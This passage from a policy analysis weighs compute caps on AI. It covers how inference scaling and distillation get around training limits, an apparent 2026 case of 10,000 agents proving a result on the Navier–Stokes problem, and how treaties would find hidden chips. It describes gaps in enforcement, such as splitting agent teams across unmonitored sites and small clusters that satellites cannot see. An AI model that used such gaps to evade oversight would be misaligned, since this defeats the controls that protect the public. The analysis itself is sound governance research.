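| Scher and colleagues | 8 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^23 | 7 × 10^23 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 1.11 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^24 | 8.5 × 10^23 |
| European Commission | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1.8 × 10^24 | 8.5 × 10^23, if the base counts once |
| New York's RAISE Act | 3 × 10^23 | No specific rule | No specific rule |

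Only Aguirre's method puts the distilled student over a cap of 10^24 FLOP. European and New York lawmakers had reasons to leave out teachers, because their laws impose duties on identifiable companies, and a company may know little about a teacher that someone else trained. This justification is weaker for a ban, because if teachers aren't counted, a developer can pass on what a large model learned using a small fraction of the original compute. Counting them, however, requires inspectors to find out where the training data came from.

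## Compute spent when a model is running

A developer who has reached the training cap can still get better results from a model by using more computation when it runs. The model's parameters stay the same, so the extra computation doesn't count toward a limit on training compute.

### Getting more from a finished model

A reasoning model can write more intermediate steps before it answers, or attempt the same problem many times. It can also use tools, for example by running a program and correcting its work when the program fails. Developers can combine these methods with many copies of the model, which divide the work and share their findings.

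Repeated attempts are the easiest to analyze. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a hundred independent attempts give a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and five hundred give more than 99 percent. If the model has no chance of solving the problem, extra attempts don't help. A person or a program also has to pick out the correct answer, and software can do this for a formal proof but not for a business plan.

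DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, shows how much extra computation can improve the play of a fixed network. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Toby Ord, 2025) reports that the final network was rated about 3,055, roughly the level of a human professional, when it chose moves without looking ahead. When the program searched through possible continuations, consulting the network thousands of times, it was rated 5,185. Under the usual interpretation of these ratings, the program with search would lose about one game in 200,000 to the network without it. Go suits this method unusually well because its rules determine exactly who has won.

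### Trading training compute for inference

Ord, a researcher at Oxford, draws on studies from 2021 and 2023 to estimate an exchange rate for language models. Multiplying inference by ten often improves performance as much as multiplying pre-training compute by somewhere between three and ten. Ord's rule of thumb falls within that range:

equivalent training compute = C × m^0.7

C is the model's actual training compute and m is the factor by which its inference has grown. The table applies the rule, and both ends of the range, to a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the most that MIRI's treaty allows.

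| Increase in inference | Low estimate (m^0.5) | Ord's rule (m^0.7) | High estimate (m^1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 | 10^25 |
| 100 times | 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| 1,000 times | 3.2 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 10^27 |
| 10,000 times | 10^26 | 6.3 × 10^26 | 10^28 |

Ord uses the same starting point as an example and, rounding the result up, suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^27 FLOP if it used 10,000 times as much compute for inference. On that estimate, a developer could train a model up to MIRI's cap and then, without further training, reach the performance that Aguirre's cap allows.

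Using 10,000 times as much inference on a single question takes little compute. If an ordinary answer takes 1,000 tokens, that means 10 million tokens. Each token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model with 37 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek-V3, would need about 7.4 × 10^17 FLOP. One H100 could do that in about 12 minutes at full speed, or two hours at a tenth of that speed.

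The exchange rate doesn't hold indefinitely. Ord points out that many techniques reach a plateau beyond which more inference doesn't help, and a model of GPT-4's level might be unable to use most of a 100,000-fold increase. Developers have been raising these plateaus quickly. OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. The gains are largest in mathematics, programming and other work that takes people a long time or has checkable answers, and smaller on tasks that people do by intuition. The right-hand columns of the table are therefore a poor guide to a model's general ability.

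Extra inference also costs money every time a model is used. If each task takes a hundred times as much computation, a company's chips can handle only 1 percent as many tasks at once. Ord sees some safety advantages in this. The first systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers do, which would give researchers and governments time to study them. A thief who stole a model would still have to pay to run it. A training cap could therefore slow the spread of a dangerous ability even if it didn't prevent one. The cap offers less protection against a group with a single goal, because that group has to pay for the inference only once.

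Ord wrote when reports suggested that larger pre-training runs were bringing only modest gains, and considered what would happen if inference became the main source of progress. Epoch AI's later estimates show that training compute kept growing, so frontier developers have been able to increase both training and inference compute. A cap on training compute would push them toward inference by preventing them from scaling up training.

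### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. An agent is a running copy of a model that can use tools and take many steps toward a goal. The agents proved that the equations describing fluid flow can produce infinite speeds in a finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

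OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how staff launched separate groups of agents on different versions of several problems. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. Nearly 100 of them first solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. It also used its coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

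The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, which is less than 1 percent of the number of tokens in DeepSeek-V3's pre-training data. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

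OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens from all the attempted problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million at that price, several times the cost of a training run at MIRI's cap.

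OpenAI hasn't published the size of the model, but a rough calculation is possible with the figure of 10^12 parameters that Ord uses for models of GPT-4's level:

2 × 10^12 × (1.3 × 10^11) = 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP

Spread over 88 hours, this compute averages about 8 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or the full speed of roughly 800 H100s. The real number of chips was probably several times higher, because chips rarely reach full speed and the agents also had to read documents and one another's messages. Even so, the effort probably needed only a small fraction of a frontier developer's hardware.

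The proof is weaker evidence about models trained under a cap. The agents ran on an internal model that OpenAI calls "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, and the company switched to a further-trained version partway through. OpenAI didn't report how a single copy performed with the same number of tokens, or how 10,000 copies of an older model did, so outsiders can't tell how much of the success came from the number of agents and how much from better training.

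Credit for the result is also disputed. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had spent months on a related proof, questioned how OpenAI got its result so fast. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw Buckmaster's work before its release, but that it can't rule out that anonymized data from his use of its products helped improve its models.

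### What the proposals count

MIRI's treaty sets no limit on the total compute used for inference and allows existing models to stay in use. If it took effect today, the owner of the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof could still run as many copies as its monitored chips could support.

The limit on post-training would have some effect. Much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from teaching a model to use longer reasoning well, and developers could use only 10^23 FLOP per run to teach this to an older model. But the leading models of 2026 have already had this training. The treaty's list of approved techniques wouldn't cover a better way to organize 10,000 agents, although officials might be able to restrict research on it under its general ban on work that advances toward superintelligence.

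*Keep the Future Human* does count inference in one place, because its limit of 10^27 FLOP covers the computation used to produce an output as well as the training. But by the rough estimate above, the agents' work on Navier–Stokes would use less than 0.03 percent of that limit.

Ord considers two ways to fix a training threshold. Regulators could count inference toward the total, but this would regulate how people use a model and not just which models exist, so the same model could be legal for one customer and illegal for another. Or they could keep a high threshold for most models and set a lower one, such as 10^24 FLOP, for those trained to benefit from large amounts of inference. Ord thinks this would make the rules more complicated and leave fewer clear lines. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), also predicts that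 thresholds will become less useful for deciding which models need closer scrutiny.

### Limits on speed

Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* also propose limits in FLOP/s. The table converts these limits into H100-equivalents running at full speed. The last column shows how long that much hardware would take to reach the same plan's training-compute threshold at the same level of strictness.

| Limit | H100-equivalents | Time to reach the training figure |
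|---|---|---|
| *Keep the Future Human*, prohibition above 10^20 FLOP/s | About 100,000 | 116 days to 10^27 FLOP |
| *Keep the Future Human*, reports and hardware checks from 10^18 FLOP/s | About 1,000 | 116 days to 10^25 FLOP |
| *A Narrow Path*, prohibition above 10^19 FLOP/s | About 10,000 | 3.2 years to 10^27 FLOP |
| *A Narrow Path*, licensing from 10^17 FLOP/s | About 100 | 3.2 years to 10^25 FLOP |

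Within each plan, the ratio of speed to training compute is the same for both pairs of figures. A training cluster held to the lower speeds in *A Narrow Path* would take a very long time to reach that plan's training cap. The effect of the speeds on inference depends on what officials measure.

Aguirre's prohibition applies to the Inference Compute Rate, which *Keep the Future Human* defines as the compute used to produce the next in a series of outputs, divided by the time between outputs. For a single network running steadily, Aguirre says this is approximately the total speed of the cluster doing the inference. The essay's table of risk tiers applies the limit to a "model", but its main chapter applies it to an "AI system" made of connected networks and other software. An earlier version of the essay, *Close the Gates* (2023), limited how fast an individual neural network could run.

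Companies must report the compute of any model that runs faster than the lower figure, 10^18 FLOP/s. Chips in a high-speed cluster capable of that speed need the remote permission described earlier. Neither figure applies to a data center as a whole, which may contain several clusters and run many models.

Koopmanschap and Barten list the figures for *A Narrow Path* as processing speeds, but don't say whether they apply to a model, a cluster or a data center. A limit of 10^19 FLOP/s on data centers would rule out any site with more than about 10,000 H100s, but the same limit on models would allow a much larger site as long as the company ran several models there.

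Aguirre's figure has the same problem. According to the forum post *Slowdown After 2028*, the systems that trained Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 in 2024 each had about 100,000 H100s, or almost exactly 10^20 FLOP/s, which is Aguirre's limit. The post put the planned 2026 capacity of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s, eleven times the limit. Whether the site would break the rule depends on whether officials treat it as one system.

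A cap set in FLOP/s would also need to specify the number format. *Keep the Future Human* equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or 100 of NVIDIA's newer B200s. *Slowdown After 2028* gives chips of the B200's generation about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so reaching 10^18 FLOP/s at that precision would take about 400 of them.

### Serving a crowd or running a team

Suppose a model has 10^12 parameters and each copy writes 41 tokens a second, the average for OpenAI's group if all 10,000 agents worked throughout. Each copy then needs about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, so a cluster at Aguirre's limit could run about 1.2 million copies at that speed. A chatbot company could use them to hold separate conversations with 1.2 million people, while a research project could have them all work on one problem.

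If officials added up the compute used by every copy of a model, a popular chatbot would exceed the limit even though its conversations were unrelated. The company would have to turn customers away or spread them across different models. If officials counted each copy separately, every agent would use about a millionth of the limit, and the limit wouldn't stop a company from running millions of them together.

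A better rule would add up the compute of different copies only when they work together. Aguirre's counting method could support this, because it traces every computation that might have affected an output. The final proof depended on messages from other agents, so their work would count toward its total. The total for one customer's recipe wouldn't include the computation behind another customer's tax advice. Officials would need to monitor what the chips were doing to learn which copies were communicating.

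Even with that rule, a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s would not have stopped the Navier–Stokes effort, which by the rough estimate ran at less than 1 percent of that rate. Stopping such a group would require a limit below about 8 × 10^17 FLOP/s. If that limit applied to whole clusters, it would also prevent a company from serving more than about 10,000 people at once from one cluster.

A speed limit restricts how fast AI systems work, but not how much work they do in total. At a tenth of the speed, OpenAI's agents might have needed 37 days instead of 88 hours. This could still help with Aguirre's goal of preventing runaway progress, because if AI systems were improving their successors, a tenfold slowdown would give people more time to notice and intervene. But it would do little to stop a group from working patiently toward a dangerous result.

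Developers could also split a team of agents between sites. Training usually needs very fast connections between chips, but OpenAI's agents sent only about 8.5 messages a second in total. If most messages were a few pages long and went to a few recipients, an ordinary broadband connection could carry them. Aguirre's hardware checks apply to clusters with high-speed connections, so they might miss a team in scattered buildings. MIRI's treaty defines clusters more broadly, to include chips "networked to perform workloads together" at any connection speed, but it leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. At a tenth of full speed, 16 H100s could run about 500 copies of a model like DeepSeek-V3, each writing 41 tokens a second.

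FLOP/s is also a loose measure of how much useful work a cluster can do. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* describes an NVIDIA design in which some chips process the input and others generate the answer. Each group can specialize, so the cluster makes better use of its hardware at the same peak FLOP/s. Similarly, if a model of equal ability had a tenth as many active parameters, a company could run ten times as many copies within the same FLOP/s limit, so officials would have to lower that limit along with the training cap.

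### Why MIRI leaves inference largely free

MIRI's technical body may restrict the speed of chips, their memory or the connections between them, mainly to help inspectors tell inference from prohibited training. Training currently needs much faster connections than inference, so slower cables can prevent training while still letting people use existing models.

Scher and colleagues chose this approach because controls on inference would be more invasive and because they want the public to keep the benefits of existing models. To check whether a data center is training a new model, an inspector can look at its code, power use and network traffic. To check whether an existing model is doing dangerous research, the inspector may have to examine what people ask it and what it answers. AI companies already do some of this, for example to catch users who want help with biological weapons, but Scher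 and colleagues don't know how thorough these checks are.

The approach works only if none of those models is dangerous. Scher and colleagues warn that once someone has trained an AI that could cause a catastrophe through inference alone, governments must control inference as well as training. They say the same of an AI that could substantially automate AI development, since it might find algorithms efficient enough to make up for the limits on hardware. They see reasoning models as an early sign that AI progress may come to depend less on large training runs, and they consider a major improvement in the use of inference a serious risk to the treaty. Monitoring inference becomes harder and more expensive the longer governments wait, and might become impossible.

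That warning is more pressing now than when it was written in 2025, because by August 2026 AI was completing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level human supervision.

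## Checking compliance, and how low a cap can be enforced

To enforce a compute cap, inspectors need access to the training runs that developers declare. They also need good reason to believe that nobody is training a model on chips the inspectors don't know about. Access is easier to arrange, and MIRI's treaty describes it in detail.

### From declaration to finished model

Suppose a company wants to train a medical model with 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take about three and a half days on 1,000 H100s. Because the run is above 10^22 FLOP, the company's government must declare it and estimate its total compute before it starts. The technical body's staff examine the code and data on site or through a secure system that logs their access and guards against copying, which matters when the data include patients' records. If they can't see enough, they may refuse the run.

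The staff can use the code and data to check the company's estimate. By the usual formula, training a model with 10 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. They also need to check how many times the code goes through the data, because a second pass would double the total.

At the facility, either the American or the Chinese inspectors can refuse the run or ask for changes, but they can't remove data or storage devices. While the model trains, the technical body can use cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the operator described it accurately. If the body sees worrying abilities in the model, it can pause that run and every other run of the same kind.

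A pause is useful only if the run lasts long enough for someone to test the model. A run at the full 10^24 FLOP would take nearly 12 days on 1,000 H100s but under three hours on 100,000. The inspectors could make using fewer chips a condition of approval, but the treaty sets no minimum length for a run.

Scher and colleagues cite two American precedents for this kind of supervision. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and meat producers can't slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site. Those inspectors work for the companies' own government, though. The treaty's technical body must pass everything it learns from declarations and inspections to both the US and Chinese governments, so an American developer would have to accept that Chinese officials might learn a good deal about its methods. Scher and colleagues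 list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their plan.

### The 16-chip rule

Inspectors can monitor a training run only if they know where the chips are. The treaty therefore requires each country to put every cluster faster than 16 H100s in a facility it has declared to the technical body. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections between machines, or work together on the same job. Three standard eight-H100 servers in one building would be over this threshold.

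Governments have 120 days to find these clusters and submit a register of their locations, chip types and quantities. They must update the register at least every 90 days. Moving AI chips requires the technical body's approval and 14 days' notice from the government. Broken chips count as working ones until officials certify their destruction. Owners keep their property, and large data centers can stay where they are. A company with a small cluster might have to move it to a monitored building and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

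The number 16 comes from the training limits. At half its peak speed with 8-bit numbers, an H100 performs about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

16 × (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s

10^22 / (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

10^24 / (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 63.1 million seconds, or two years

Scher and colleagues call 50 percent use realistic but optimistic, so most clusters would take longer. They chose 16 chips partly because few individuals own that many (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and partly because smaller clusters are harder to find. They accept that the number might have to be lowered to eight.

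The timetable for finding the clusters doesn't match the treaty's legal deadline. According to an appendix, governments should be monitoring all clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They would have two years to find the rest, but the treaty's text sets a deadline of 120 days for all clusters. A hundred H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in 117 days, so the owner of an undiscovered cluster of nearly that size could train about six models at the cap, one after another, within the two years.

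New chips are easier to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. Under the treaty, officials would follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared facility, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

### Where enforcement fails first

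In their July 2026 paper, Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three problems: preventing violations at monitored facilities, keeping new chips from going anywhere else, and finding chips that are already hidden. For each, they ask how small a facility can be before the available methods stop working.

They expect governments to keep control of monitored facilities even under a very low cap. Inspectors monitor individual chips and can cut power to the whole building if they can't tell what the chips are doing. So few factories can make new chips that governments could halt production if tracking failed. If simpler chips were enough to violate the cap, secret factories would become more practical, but they would still be easier to spot than the data centers they supplied.

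Finding hidden chips is the first problem to become unmanageable. Epoch AI has identified facilities that house 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or about 3 million. The share is low partly because Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

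A million H100s in one place would be hard to hide because they would draw about a gigawatt. But 10,000 of them could reach MIRI's cap in 28 hours. Some missing chips may be in China. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had delivered between 100,000 and a million H100s there by 2025.

The table lists Koopmanschap and Barten's findings on facilities that nobody is trying to conceal, and how long each facility would take to reach MIRI's cap.

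| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | How visible it is | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Hard to miss | 2.8 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Satellites reliably pick out its large cooling equipment | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Its cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive outside, and it uses about as much power as many ordinary businesses | 117 days |

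Electricity records are less useful for finding smaller data centers. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, few enough for investigators to check. The estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000 for those above 0.1 megawatts, and at that level investigators would also have to rule out millions of other commercial customers.

The 10-megawatt figure for satellite detection comes from one researcher's image classifier, which found every larger facility in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one study can't establish the smallest detectable size, and that intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and colleagues similarly thought clusters of 10,000 chips would probably be fairly easy to find, were unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expected those below 100 to be hard to find.

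Deliberate concealment makes compliance harder to check. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can then rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Yet in their survey of eight proposals, they found no measures for detecting hidden facilities in *Keep the Future Human* or the Pause Button paper. Both focus on chips that regulators already know about.

### The facility size behind each cap

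A lower cap lets a smaller facility commit a violation. The number of H100s that can reach a cap of C FLOP in T seconds is

n = C / (9.9 × 10^14 × T)

The next table gives this number for a 117-day run, about as long as a large commercial training run, and for a two-year run, the length that MIRI treats as impractical.

| Cap (FLOP) | H100s needed in 117 days | H100s needed in two years |
|---|---|---|
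| 10^27 | 100,000 | 16,000 |
| 10^26 | 10,000 | 1,600 |
| 10^25 | 1,000 | 160 |
| 10^24 | 100 | 16 |
| 10^23 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 10^22 | 1 | Less than 1 |

Satellites can therefore help enforce a cap down to about 10^26 FLOP against a developer who trains for four months. A developer willing to train for two years could reach about 6 × 10^26 FLOP on 10,000 H100s, so satellites would not be enough to enforce a cap below that level against them.

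Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP starts above both figures. If officials lowered it threefold a year to keep up with better algorithms, it would reach 10^26 in 2.1 years. If they lowered it tenfold a year, it would get there in one. MIRI's cap starts at 10^24 FLOP. Someone could exceed it in four months with only 100 chips, in a building that looks ordinary from outside, so satellites would be little help even on the treaty's first day.

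Scher and colleagues plan for this by combining many sources, including mandatory reports, sales records, interviews with technicians and rewards for people who hand in their chips. They rate supply records and whistleblowers as very useful to foreign verifiers even for clusters of 16. Koopmanschap and Barten are less confident, because a small facility has fewer employees and leaves fewer records. Neither group has data on how often these methods succeed, so the lower part of the range is based on judgment.

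Faster hardware makes the problem worse, because satellites detect cooling equipment, and the amount a site needs depends on its power use, not its FLOP. If new chips did twice as much computation for the same electricity, a 10-megawatt site would hold 20,000 H100-equivalents, and the lowest cap that satellites could enforce against a four-month run would rise to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Meanwhile, officials would have to lower the cap as algorithms improved.

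If MIRI's cap fell to 10^22 FLOP, which would take 4.2 years at threefold annual progress, a single H100 could exceed it in under four months. Officials would then have to monitor individual privately owned chips, and perhaps soon gaming computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

A cap that inspectors can't fully enforce may still be better than a higher cap that they can fully enforce. Suppose a government violated MIRI's treaty by hiding 10,000 H100s and training on them for four months. It would reach 10^26 FLOP, a tenth of what Aguirre's cap would allow a licensed company. The hidden program would be dangerous mainly because nobody was supervising it and everyone else had stopped.

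### Inspecting a suspicious site

A country with credible information about a hidden facility can ask the treaty's Executive Council for a challenge inspection. If the council agrees, the host must open the site within 24 hours, and officials can meanwhile watch the building and search people and vehicles as they leave. Both the accusing and the accused country must approve the members of the inspection team.

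No country has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year. There are at least 1,325 data centers above one megawatt by the high estimate, and possibly many more, so inspectors could follow up good leads but couldn't search for hidden sites at random.

The voting rule is a bigger weakness, because the council needs consensus and the United States or China could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries run independent intelligence operations, and all parties promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and sensors. A country accused of a violation must also reply within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. But if the Chinese government refused to let inspectors into a building, American officials would have to decide what to do based on US intelligence.

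### The dispute over 150 kilotons

The United States and the Soviet Union spent more than a decade arguing over a numerical limit of this kind. In the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), usually called the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, they agreed to limit underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that American officials had also considered 75 and 100 kilotons. All three limits were easy enough to monitor, and the negotiators most likely chose the highest because it would have the least effect on the US weapons program.

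American analysts estimated Soviet yields from the strength of distant seismic waves, using a formula based on tests in Nevada and the Sahara. Hot rock beneath Nevada weakens these waves, but the rock beneath the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carries them well, so the formula made Soviet explosions look too large. An American test in Alaska had shown the problem in 1965, when the formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion.

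The treaty's limit took effect in 1976, and the US Air Force soon began reporting Soviet tests well above it. A scientific panel conceded the next year that the formula needed a correction for geology, but recommended only about half of what the data suggested. From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

Random error made the argument harder to settle. Officials described the seismic method as accurate to within a factor of two, which meant that 95 percent of readings for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300. Some told Congress that the Soviets could therefore test at twice the limit without detection. van der Vink and Paine explain why this was wrong. A 300-kiloton test had less than a 1-in-40 chance of looking legal, and the same chance of looking like 600 kilotons or more. Analysts could also have reduced the error by combining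 independent methods. If each of Z methods is accurate to within a factor of K, together they are accurate to within

F = K^(1/√Z)

Two methods that are each good to a factor of 2 give a combined factor of 1.6, and three give 1.5.

Scientists disagreed about the accusations at the time. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, argued that the claims of cheating arose because geology hadn't been properly allowed for, but *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, argued that remote seismic methods weren't accurate enough to verify the limit.

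The two governments eventually settled the matter by measuring tests on site. The Americans put a cable in a hole about ten meters from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, and the speed of the crushing indicated the yield. When Soviet scientists watched the method used in Nevada in 1988, the cable measurements put an American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, apparently a violation. Soviet seismic measurements put it at 140. The US State Department said that the test had complied with the treaty, and its ambassador said that neither side had a problem with it.

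A new protocol gave each country the right to take its own measurements at any of the other's tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, and to inspect the site of any test planned above 35 kilotons. It also set up a joint commission. An earlier understanding had already excused one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. The treaty came into force on December 11, 1990, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits to the joint experiments of 1988.

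van der Vink and Paine give a more political explanation. They argue that the Reagan and Bush administrations prolonged the argument over measurement because they opposed a complete test ban, and that the agencies judging whether a ban was verifiable didn't want one. Both worked for organizations that had helped to set up seismic stations in the Soviet Union, so they had a stake in the argument. But the US government did reject an offer to put more stations there while complaining about the lack of data.

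A compute treaty could borrow several of these arrangements. The two usual ways of estimating training compute differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, so one could put a run at 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just under MIRI's cap, and the other above it, at nearly 1.3 × 10^24. Inspectors could reduce the disagreement by running a job of known size on the same chips and recording the time and power it took, much as a nuclear test of known yield would have corrected the seismic formula.

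MIRI's treaty doesn't excuse small breaches. Such an allowance is less necessary for training runs than for nuclear tests, because a developer can stop training as the compute count approaches the limit, while nobody can stop a nuclear explosion halfway. It would still be useful when inspectors have to reconstruct an old run from incomplete records.

The nuclear precedent is less useful for finding hidden facilities, because a secret training run produces no signal like the seismic waves from a nuclear test. Seismic stations around the world can detect any explosion of 150 kilotons, so the two governments had to argue only about its size.

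### Checks built into the chips

Inspectors would have less to do if the chips could report or limit their own use. In the Pause Button paper, Al Ramiah and colleagues propose chips that enforce a ceiling on FLOP, need a valid license to operate, or connect only to a fixed set of other chips. They acknowledge that some of these mechanisms aren't ready for use.

Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that engineers would need two to five years to build controls that could withstand a capable government that feared getting caught. Weaker versions might take only months. In 2025, they knew of no significant progress and thought engineers would still need two to five years, which would mean the controls would be ready between 2027 and 2030. They hope that engineers could add the controls to existing chips in another one to two years, if officials were already tracking those chips. Until then,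 their treaty relies on people at the site, and chips that inspectors can't adequately monitor must stay switched off.

The 2026 debate in Washington is about a much simpler function, checking where a chip is. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes location checks as a key proposal for enforcing export controls against smugglers. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require them for advanced AI chips. Companies might comply through inspections, written statements or signals from the chips. In November 2026, the bill was under consideration for the Senate's annual defense legislation.

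The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the requirements in March 2026 as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster has said that Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment, so the only source for the claim is Foster, a cosponsor of the bill.

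Location checks would help keep the treaty's register of chips accurate. They wouldn't measure compliance with the cap, because a chip's location doesn't show whether it is training a new model or running an old one. They also wouldn't help find chips that lack the feature. In 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that chips then in use had no tracking software and that owners would have to install it voluntarily. Investigators looking for the million or so missing chips would therefore still depend mostly on sales records and informants.

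## What meeting or breaking the cap means in law

A developer may exceed the compute cap and build something harmless, or stay under it and build something the ban forbids. A law therefore needs rules for what a breach proves and how far compliance protects a developer. MIRI's treaty has a strict rule about breach but leaves the effect of compliance unclear.

### When a developer exceeds the limit

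Under Article II(2)(a) of the treaty by Scher and colleagues, AI development "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence" if it violates the limits in Article IV without the technical body's explicit authorization.

The aim matters because Article I forbids states to "seek to develop" superintelligence, and Article XII lets them take "Protective Actions" against activities "aimed at" developing it. Nobody can observe an aim directly, so a government with a huge unauthorized training run could claim that it only wanted a better weather model. Because of the assumption, its accusers would not have to disprove that claim and would need to prove only the amount of compute and the lack of authorization.

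Protective Actions include sabotaging a project through cyberattacks, seizing chips and destroying data centers by military force. The acting country needs credible evidence, and its action must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, it must try measures such as sanctions first. It must also publish its reasons, its targets and the terms for stopping. The Executive Council reviews the action. Under these conditions, a run 5 percent over the cap would hardly justify an airstrike, but the accused country couldn't defend itself by arguing about what the run was for.

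Scher and colleagues don't explain whether a country can rebut the assumption, but the treaty's wording suggests that it can't. The article has no "unless" clause, and its phrase "shall be assumed" is firmer than the treaty's terms for chip sales. Sales between members carry a "presumption of approval" and sales to outsiders a "presumption of denial", which both leave room for exceptions. The accused country can still use the treaty's dispute procedure to show that the run stayed within the limit or that officials had authorized it. If it can show neither, an innocent purpose might persuade the council to choose a mild response, such as extra monitoring instead of the surrender of hardware, but it wouldn't change the legal finding.

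The rule can be this strict because a developer with an innocent purpose has a chance to prove it before the run. The developer of the driving model described earlier, which needs 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, can apply for an exemption and show officials the road data and training code. It would offer much the same evidence if it had to defend itself afterward. Applying first means that officials decide before anything dangerous exists, and that the developer has to persuade them.

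The treaty handles honest mistakes less well. Suppose a company has approval for 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP, but a software fault keeps the run going to 1.05 × 10^24. When the company's government finds out, Article IV requires the government to report the run and halt it if it is still going. The run may resume only with the technical body's approval, which implies that officials can forgive an accident. But no clause says that a prompt report cancels the assumption of an attempt at superintelligence. Read literally, the treaty makes the government's own report proof of such an attempt, which gives the government a reason to keep quiet. The drafters could fix this by exempting accidents that a government reports promptly.

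They could also make clear which limits count. A secret run of 5 × 10^22 FLOP is below the cap but above the level at which a developer needs approval. If "the limits described in Article IV" means only the caps, the assumption doesn't apply to that run. Including the approval level fits the treaty's purpose better, because someone with a much more efficient algorithm might not need to exceed the cap.

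The assumption is easier to defend in a dispute between governments than in a criminal trial. The treaty requires countries to punish restricted research in proportion to the violation, but it leaves the penalties for oversized training runs to national law. Scher and colleagues suggest in a footnote that countries might consider making it a crime against humanity to deliberately seek superintelligence. A prosecutor would then have to prove intent, and an American judge couldn't tell jurors to presume it. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court set aside a conviction for deliberate homicide because jurors might have thought the law required them to presume intent. Congress could avoid the problem by making it a crime to knowingly exceed the cap without permission, whatever the purpose.

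### When a developer stays under the limit

A hypothetical law sets a cap of 10^24 FLOP and bans any AI that can carry out AI research without human help. A company trains a model with 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Six weeks later, its testers find that the model can design and train a better successor unaided. The table shows what would happen under three rules drafters could choose.

| Effect of staying under the cap | Is the model legal? | Who has to prove what | Main evidence |
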